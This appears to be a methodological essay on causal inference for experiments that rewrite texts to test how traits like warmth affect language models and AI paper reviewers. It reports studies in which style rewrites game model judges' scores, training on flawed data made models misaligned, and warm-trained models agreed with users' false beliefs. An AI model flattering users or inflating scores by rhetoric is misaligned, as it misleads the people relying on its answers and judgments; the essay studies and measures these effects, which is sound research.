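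*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) used opposite-direction rewrites as a control to study how wording affects the scores that language models give to scientific papers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each of 120 conference submissions in six pairs of opposite styles, always starting from the original. Five models then reviewed the rewritten papers. The study involved no training, but it shows how the control works.

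If opposite styles have equal and opposite effects, the average of the two score changes is the effect of rewriting itself, and half the gap between them is the effect of the style. The table applies this calculation to the average score changes.

| Style, in the positive direction | Positive rewrite | Negative rewrite | Shared part | Effect of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More emphasis on the evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | −0.01 | 0.30 |
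| Bolder claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | −0.08 | 0.27 |
| Broader scope | +0.14 | −0.29 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Contributions made prominent | +0.19 | +0.05 | +0.12 | 0.07 |
| More formal and technical | +0.14 | +0.03 | +0.09 | 0.05 |
| More complex language | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

Making contributions more prominent raised scores by 0.19 points, but making them less prominent also raised scores. This suggests that about two thirds of the 0.19-point gain came from rewriting itself, regardless of direction. If researchers had tested only the rewrites that made contributions more prominent, they would have attributed the whole gain to the style.

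The equal-and-opposite assumption is hard to check without a placebo. For novelty, rewriting itself may have lowered scores by 0.08, or modest claims may hurt a paper more than bold ones help it. Comparing two rewrites also helps if the original scores were partly luck. Papers with low original scores tended to gain from rewriting and those with high scores tended to lose, which luck would explain. This pattern affects any comparison with the original score, but it largely cancels between two rewrites of the same paper.

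**Length matching and regression.** Length matching can change a conclusion. Rao and colleagues found that near-instant recovery from misalignment largely vanished with it. Regression instead leaves the text unchanged and estimates how much of the difference length explains. Ibrahim and colleagues used it to adjust for the length of their models' test answers. But warmth training had shortened those answers, so the adjustment also removes any part of warmth's effect that comes from shorter answers. Whether to remove that part depends on the question, and a developer deciding whether to release a warm model would want to include it.

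Adjusting for the length of the training text is harder. With two arms, one warm and long and the other plain and short, no regression can separate warmth from length, because they always change together. The experimenter needs four arms: plain and short, plain and long, warm and short, and warm and long. In the invented example, their error rates are 20%, 19%, 23% and 26%, so the interaction is 26 − 23 − 19 + 20 = 4 points. This design measures the interaction that RATE assumes is absent, but only for the one feature the experimenter thought to vary.

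An experimenter can also make several versions of the data with **graded doses** of the trait. Suppose a model trained on the originals gets 20% of questions wrong, and models trained on placebo, mildly warm and very warm rewrites get 23%, 25% and 27% wrong. Rewriting itself adds 3 points, and each step of warmth adds 2 more. This works only if the zero dose is a placebo. If the experimenter instead varied the dose by mixing warm rewrites with untouched originals, the rewriter's other changes would increase along with the warmth.

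*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) used three strengths of instruction, from light proofreading to a full improvement in fluency, to test whether rewriting hides a writer's native language. But it averaged the results over the three strengths, which discards information about how the effect varies with strength. The same instruction can also change a trait by different amounts when different models do the rewriting. Under the ordinary review instructions in the study by Li and colleagues, positive rewrites raised scores by an average of 0.08 points when GPT-5.5 wrote them and 0.19 when Opus 4.8 did. The experimenter therefore has to measure how much of the trait the finished text contains.

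Training for longer can also make a model warmer, but it is a poor substitute for a dose because each extra pass through the data makes other changes to the model more likely.

### Bounding the damage in model judges

An experiment can also assess how much harm a rewriter's errors could do, instead of cancelling them. Shin and Sala (November 2026) did this in *VoirDire* for panels of language-model judges. Judges may agree because an answer is good, or because they all like its formatting. Shin and Sala prove that, in a simple model of such a panel, no number of ordinary scores can separate these two causes. Rewrites that change the formatting but not the quality can separate them.

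VoirDire changes surface features of a sample of texts, such as formatting, wordiness or the order of two candidate answers. The same judges score each text before and after. If x is the list of a panel's scores for a text and x′ the list for its altered version, the method averages the matrix

(x′ − x)(x′ − x)ᵀ

over all the pairs. This matrix records which judges react to surface changes and which react together. VoirDire then reduces the parts of the scores that follow these patterns, and generally gives less weight to judges that react strongly.

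The method beat the best existing way of combining judges on 11 of 12 datasets. Its largest gains were a 26.8% cut in average error when predicting the star ratings of Yelp reviews and a 5.3 percentage point increase in accuracy on a benchmark of paired answers. It used only 32 pairs for each kind of change, but choosing which kinds to use required some texts with known scores.

The theory limits how far the estimated pattern of reactions, scaled so that the strongest counts as 1, can be from the true one:

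error ≤ 2 × (systematic error + sampling error) / strength of the strongest true reaction

Adding more pairs reduces sampling error but not the systematic error that comes from noisy judges and from rewrites that accidentally change the quality of a text. In a simulation with 24 judges, Shin and Sala calculated that, even with unlimited pairs, the error grew as rewrites changed the quality more often or by a larger amount. In another simulation, where the rewrites were perfect, going from 4 to 512 pairs of each kind cut the panel's average error from 0.942 to 0.582, close to the 0.567 of a method given the true pattern.

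Rare faults can matter more than their number suggests. One term in the limit on systematic error is

2DR√π

where π is the share of rewrites that change the quality, R is the size of those changes, and D is the size of the intended surface effect. Because of the square root, reducing the share of faulty rewrites from 4% to 1% only halves this term.

These limits apply to judges' scores, not to models trained on rewritten text. But training experiments often rely on such judges, including the one that marked down harmless answers for swearing. An experimenter could build a panel, have it score harmless answers with and without added profanity, and use VoirDire to reduce its reaction to the swearing. But if some of the profane versions were also hostile, this would also reduce the panel's reaction to hostility, and adding more pairs of the same kind would not fix the problem.

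## What causal claims can these designs support?

Placebo arms, length matching and double rewrites make the comparison between two corpora cleaner, but they don't establish how far the result generalizes. For example, an experimenter who trained one model on one set of GPT-4o's rewrites may want to conclude that warmth makes language models less accurate. The table lists four possible claims from weakest to strongest. Each requires its own premises and those of the claims above it.

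| Claim | Added premise | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| This rewritten corpus changed this model | The gap between arms is larger than chance variation between training runs would produce | Several runs per arm with different seeds and otherwise identical settings |
| This rewriting instruction has the effect across models | The result does not depend on one rewriter, one set of rewrites or one starting model | Several rewriters and student models in every combination, with fresh rewrites |
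| The trait has the effect however it is produced | Different ways of producing the trait have similar effects, and their side effects don't explain the result | Arms that express the trait differently or vary its components, and methods that need no rewritten text |
| The trait has the effect in deployed systems | Later training does not remove the effect, and real users' messages resemble the test | A developer's full training process run with and without the trait, tested on real conversations |

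### Why the training run is the unit

When training data is rewritten to test a trait, each training run counts as one observation. In a drug trial, each patient counts as one because one patient's pill normally has no effect on another patient. This is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption, which training text violates. Training updates the model's parameters after every batch, so making one reply warmer changes the parameters the model has when it learns from later replies. The interaction can be strong. For example, bad health advice made GPT-4o misaligned only above a certain share of the training data. Individual replies therefore have no fixed effect to average.

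Scoring more answers measures each trained model more precisely, but it doesn't add models. Ibrahim and colleagues analysed 439,792 answers from ten models, or about 44,000 per model. To see how little such numbers can help, suppose an experiment compares a warm arm with a placebo arm, using k runs per arm and m scored answers per run. Let p be the share of wrong answers and σ the standard deviation of the error rate between runs. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the difference between arms, is

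SE = √[(2/k) × (σ² + p(1 − p)/m)]

The table assumes that 20% of answers are wrong and that σ is 2 percentage points.

| Runs per arm | Answers per run | Total answers | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,400 | 8,800 | 2.95 |
| 1 | 44,000 | 88,000 | 2.84 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 44,000 | 440,000 | 1.27 |

Ten times as many answers barely reduce the error if each arm has only one run, whereas five runs per arm halve it with less than a quarter of the answers. Treating the 88,000 answers as independent would leave out σ and give a standard error of 0.27 points, about a tenth of the true figure. Answers to the same question are also not independent, and the warmth study asked its models 1,625 questions under 18 conditions.

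The experimenter also has to estimate σ, and two runs per arm are too few to do it well. If the estimate happened to equal the true value of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval would be ±8.6 points with two runs per arm and ±2.9 points with five.

Ibrahim and colleagues used five different models, a form of replication that helps estimate the average effect across models. But with only one warm version of each, nobody can tell whether a model that lost less accuracy than the others is less susceptible to the effect or whether the difference came from chance in training. Repeating the training of even one model would help distinguish these explanations.

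### One instruction, different rewriters

Training with several seeds on one rewritten corpus supports a claim about that corpus only. A rewriter's output is usually somewhat random, so the same instruction could have produced a different corpus. Suppose the measured effect has a standard deviation of 1 point across such corpora and 2 points across runs on the same corpus. Training five models on one corpus gives the arm's average a variance of 1² + 2²/5 = 1.8. Training each of the five on its own fresh rewrites reduces the variance to (1² + 2²)/5 = 1. The second design requires more rewriting but no more training.

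Changing the rewriter can make a larger difference. The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) describes two imaginary randomised trials of an operation, with identical populations and protocols. The protocol doesn't specify which surgeon treats which patient. In one trial, experienced surgeons operate on the high-risk patients and almost nobody dies. In the other, the hospital assigns surgeons without considering risk or experience, and far more patients die. Neither result is wrong, because the trials tested different versions of the treatment.

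The effect of a rewriting instruction can depend on which model carries it out, just as the effect of a surgical protocol can depend on the surgeon. One model told to make replies warmer may add reassurance to every medical answer, while another may add it mainly to conversations about hobbies. The two rewritten corpora could be equally warm on average and still have different effects on a trained model's medical accuracy.

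A more detailed instruction leaves less for the rewriter to interpret, but it may also change which trait is being tested. Reber and colleagues compare the instruction "more helpful" with one that also asks for additional relevant information. The longer instruction is clearer, but a result based on it applies to a narrower kind of helpfulness.

### Can a trait be varied alone?

To say that warmth itself makes models less accurate, an experimenter has to assume that it makes little difference how the text became warm. Epidemiologists have long argued about a similar assumption. In an example by Hernán and Robins, a man gains 20 kilograms by the age of 40. He has a fatal heart attack at 49 if he gains the weight by exercising less, but not if he gains it by eating more. "Weight gain of 20 kg" is too vague a treatment to have a single outcome, because whatever causes the gain may also affect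 the heart in other ways.

Their remedy is to specify the treatment until "no meaningful vagueness remains". The specification can leave out details that experts agree make no difference, such as whether people run clockwise or anticlockwise around a park. But no test can show that a specification is complete, and experts may change their minds. In research on rewriting, for example, few people would have thought to specify the rewriter's system prompt before experiments showed that a liking for dolphins could pass through faithful paraphrases.

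Other researchers consider the requirement too strict. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (Pearl, 2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl accepts that body mass index is only a rough measure of obesity, but argues that something can have a well-defined effect even if it is hard to measure. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that the requirement would stop high blood pressure and inherited cancer mutations from counting as causes, because they are states and not treatments.

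The philosopher Zili Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, separates two problems that this argument tends to mix. The first is that a variable can combine components with different effects. Total cholesterol includes LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. The same total can therefore carry different risks, and even a perfect intervention on the total would have no definite effect. The second problem is that an intervention can have side effects. Exercise reduces obesity but also affects health in other ways. Obesity may still have a definite effect, which researchers may be able to recover by measuring and subtracting the side effects.

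Dong takes the standard for a perfect intervention from the philosopher James Woodward. An intervention on a cause X, meant to reveal its effect on an outcome Y, should meet three conditions:

1. It sets X independently of X's usual causes.
2. It affects Y only through X.
3. It is unrelated to other causes of Y.

Rewriting the same replies in every arm meets the third condition, because the experimenter decides which arm is warm regardless of content. Whether it meets the first depends on the instruction. Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, distinguish hard interventions, which replace a variable's usual causes, from soft ones, which leave them in place. Giving everyone an extra $10,000 a year is a soft intervention on income, since income still depends on education. The instruction "Make this reply warmer" is also soft. If advice was warmer than coding help in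 the original corpus, it probably still is in the rewrite, so a model can still learn to associate warmth with certain topics. An instruction to give every reply the same high level of warmth is closer to a hard intervention.

Rewriting usually fails the second condition, because the rewriter also changes length, firmness or grammar, and these changes can themselves affect the model. Philosophers call such interventions "fat-handed". Placebo rewrites and the other corrections can remove some of these side effects, but if the trait is itself a mixture, they can't make its effect well defined.

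Researchers who study how texts affect human readers have stated the problem more formally. In *The Confounder Trap* (2026), the treatment and the attributes that might confound it are both functions of the same text. If W is the text, T = t(W) is the trait and Z = z(W) is everything else in the text that affects the outcome. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2024) introduces an assumption called separability, which is that someone could change the trait without altering the confounding features. For a counterfactual pair, this means that a text W′ must exist with

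t(W′) ≠ t(W) and z(W′) = z(W)

A better rewriter can more often find a text that changes the trait while keeping Z fixed, but sometimes no such text exists. Suppose the trait is "tells users that their reasoning makes sense" and Z includes whether the reply agrees with the user. If the user's reasoning is wrong, any rewrite that adds or removes the trait also changes whether the reply agrees with the user.

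*The Confounder Trap* suggests that traits are easier to define when particular words determine whether a text has them, because we can reasonably assume that readers will recognise them. Swearing and gendered pronouns come close to this, but readers judge warmth from the whole reply.

*Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) describes an older line of work, including studies by Fong and Grimmer, that discovers possible treatments from a collection of documents instead of starting with a trait the researcher has chosen. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami et al., 2018) warns that discovering treatments this way can violate the stable unit treatment value assumption, because how researchers classify one text may then depend on the others. A rewriting experiment has a related problem if the experimenter revises the definition of warmth after seeing which rewrites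 changed the model. The experimenter can avoid this by using one set of texts to settle the definition and another to test the effect of warmth.

### Is validation part of warmth?

Ibrahim and colleagues define a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent. This definition would suit a study of whether people trust a chatbot. In a similar example from Hernán and Robins, about obesity and hiring, the treatment is obesity as the employer perceives it, so its biological origin may not matter. But a model learns from the words themselves, so two replies that people find equally warm could affect it differently.

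In the warmth study, the warm replies also validated the user, which overlaps with one of the outcomes, whether the model went along with false beliefs. Suppose a user has doubled the dose of a herbal medicine because "it's natural", and the warm reply begins "That makes total sense" before explaining the danger. Training on many such replies directly teaches a model to agree with mistaken people, so its later sycophancy would be only partly a side effect of warmth.

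This matters less for general knowledge questions in which the user stated no belief. The warm models made more mistakes on those too, even though there was nothing to agree with. It matters more for personal advice, where Ibrahim and colleagues report early evidence that warm models affirmed users when they should not have.

One reply is that developers train the whole bundle of traits together, so a developer deciding whether to train on replies like these needs to know only the combined effect. Companies describe the personalities they want in broad terms, such as "empathetic" and "engaging", and Ibrahim and colleagues expect many makers of companionship apps to keep using fine-tuning similar to that in their study. Similarly, medical researchers sometimes leave parts of a treatment unspecified so that a trial reflects ordinary practice.

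The reply is a good defence of the claim about the instruction, but it doesn't support claims about warmth produced in other ways. It also assumes that other developers' bundles have similar ingredients. Suppose validation adds 6 points to the error rate, empathy adds 1 and informality adds nothing. Training on all three would raise a model's error rate by 7 points, while leaving out validation would raise it by only 1, yet companies using either approach would describe their models as warm.

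Leaving out validation would change which effect is estimated, rather than give a cleaner estimate of the same one. As Dong argues about cholesterol, holding one component fixed amounts to replacing the original variable with its components. It would be more informative to train four arms, one for each combination of friendliness and validation being present or absent, and report each effect and their interaction. A simpler check would be to remove from all arms every conversation in which the user states something false, and retrain. If the warm models still agreed with false beliefs more often, direct practice in agreeing with mistaken users could not fully explain this.

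### What a tone implies about the speaker

Even a rewrite that changes only tone may lead a model to infer other things about the speaker. Political scientists have studied the same problem in surveys. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) asked 3,080 Americans about an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons. A random half read that the country was a democracy, and the rest read that it was not. They then asked respondents about ten background features, such as the country's religion and its trade with the United States.

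In the basic version of the survey, all ten answers differed between the groups. People who read that the country was a democracy were more likely to think it was rich, mostly white and Christian, and an American ally. If they were also less willing to attack it, the reason might have been any of these beliefs. Dafoe and colleagues call the missing condition information equivalence. If B is a respondent's beliefs about the background and Z is the version of the text, it requires

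B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)

Training may violate this condition in a similar way. If a model has learned from human writing that warm people avoid arguments, training on warm replies may make the model avoid arguments too. A fidelity judge would not flag those replies, because every fact in them is unchanged.

Dafoe and colleagues tested three remedies, two of which suggest controls for training experiments. Telling respondents that the situation was general rather than about a specific country had little effect. Adding details about trade, alliances and military strength reduced the differences on those subjects and closely related ones, but not on others. In a training experiment, the equivalent would be to make the speaker equally expert and equally willing to disagree in both arms. However, fixing too many details makes a description implausible. A warm reply that has to match a cold one in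 length, grammar and firmness may sound unnatural.

The most effective remedy gave the difference an accidental cause. In one version, an assassin killed the president and the army took over, while in the other the president survived and the country remained a democracy. This reduced most of the differences considerably. For training, an experimenter could add a system prompt to every arm saying that the tone was chosen at random, so that warmth would reveal less about the speaker's character. The study of insecure code had a comparable arm, in which users asked for the same flawed code and it did not produce similar misalignment. But adding the system prompt also changes the treatment, because the model may learn to be warm only when the prompt is present.

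An experimenter could also adapt the survey's questions about background features by asking the trained models what age, education or political views the assistant seems to have. If the warm and placebo arms gave different answers, the warmer tone would also have affected the background the model attributes to the assistant.

### Direct effects and effects through a persona

Whether these inferences count as errors in the experiment depends on what it is meant to measure. They are part of the total effect of training on warm text, so a developer would want to include them. But a researcher who wants to know why accuracy fell has to separate them from the direct effect of the tone.

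For example, a model might learn to begin every answer with a sympathetic sentence, which makes it harder to follow with a firm "no". That would be a direct effect. Alternatively, the model might come to imitate a kind of person who is both warm and reluctant to contradict anyone, so that the errors come from the persona. Let e(t, p) be the error rate when the training text has tone t (0 for plain, 1 for warm) and the model has persona p (0 for the original, 1 for the new one). Then

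total effect = e(1,1) − e(0,0)

direct effect = e(1,0) − e(0,0)

effect through the persona = e(1,1) − e(1,0)

Suppose the plain model gets 20% of answers wrong and the warm model gets 28% wrong, while a warm model that kept its original persona would get 22% wrong. The direct effect of warmth is then 2 points, and the effect through the persona is 6. Rewriting alone can't produce the 22% figure, because training on warm text changes both the tone and the persona.

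Prompting can test parts of this explanation without further training. An experimenter could ask the original model to play someone who hates conflict but writes plainly. If the model made more errors than it normally does, that would show that the persona can cause them without warm wording. The experimenter could also tell the warm model to answer in a plain tone. If it did so and the errors remained, warm wording could not be their immediate cause.

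The prompts in the warmth study were less specific, but they still reduced accuracy by up to 14 points in Qwen and 12 in Llama 70B when false beliefs were present. Ibrahim and colleagues treat the similar results from prompting and fine-tuning as evidence of a real trade-off between warmth and accuracy. But the prompts contained the same instructions for warmth as the rewriting, so both methods tested the same bundle of instructions. The similar results make it less likely that damage from fine-tuning explains the drop in accuracy, but they don't show that another kind of warmth would have the same effect.

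Activation steering can test the persona's effect more directly. Subtracting a steering vector for an agreeable character from the warm model's internal activity should reduce its errors if the persona causes them. If the answers still sound warm, the resulting error rate estimates e(1,0). Adding the vector to the plain model's activity estimates the remaining combination, e(0,1). If e(0,1) were 23%, the persona would add 3 points to a plain model's error rate but 6 to a warm one's, so its effect would depend on the tone.

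Work on other traits suggests that this could succeed. Strengthening a feature associated with morally questionable characters made GPT-4o misaligned, and reversing the change along a single vector removed more than half of a preference that a model had acquired through subliminal learning. But steering can be fat-handed too, because a vector for agreeableness may also carry some of the warmth or reduce the model's general ability. The experimenter should check how warm the steered answers sound, test the model's general knowledge, and compare the results with those from a random vector of the same length.

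Ibrahim and colleagues leave the mechanism to future research but suggest two possible origins for the effect. Warmth and honesty may often conflict in people's conversations, or the human raters who helped train the models may have rewarded warmth over correctness. Fine-tuning a base model, which has had no training from raters, could help separate these explanations. If warm replies also made a base model less accurate than placebo replies did, the effect would not require raters' preferences.

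### From experiments to deployed systems

A real effect in an experiment can be much smaller or larger in a product. In the surgery example, a new community that follows the trial's protocol exactly will still get a different result if its surgeons are more or less experienced. Chatbots likewise differ in how developers train them and what users ask.

Ibrahim and colleagues give reasons why their results could understate or overstate the harm in real products. They trained on varied conversations, whereas a companionship app might use more intimate and emotional ones, which could do more harm. But commercial developers may use more elaborate training that reduces the problem, and real users may seldom combine a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question in one message.

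The effect on users depends heavily on how common such messages are. Suppose 30% of messages are factual questions, and one in 20 of those also expresses sadness. If warmth adds 7 errors per 100 ordinary questions and 12 per 100 sad ones, the number of extra errors per 100 messages is

30 × (0.95 × 0.07 + 0.05 × 0.12) ≈ 2.2

The additional effect of sadness accounts for less than 0.1 of these, although those few errors may affect the people least able to cope with them.

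Ibrahim and colleagues also cite OpenAI's decision to reverse a change to its chatbot's personality because of concerns about sycophancy. This case shows that sycophancy occurs in real products, but it is weak evidence about warmth because we can't tell from a single update without a control arm which of its changes was responsible.

A developer could get much better evidence by training its production model with and without the warm replies, keeping every later stage the same, and comparing the two versions on a random sample of real conversations. Outside researchers can't do this with a closed model, but they could add warm or placebo replies to an open model's published training recipe and check whether the difference persists through the remaining stages.
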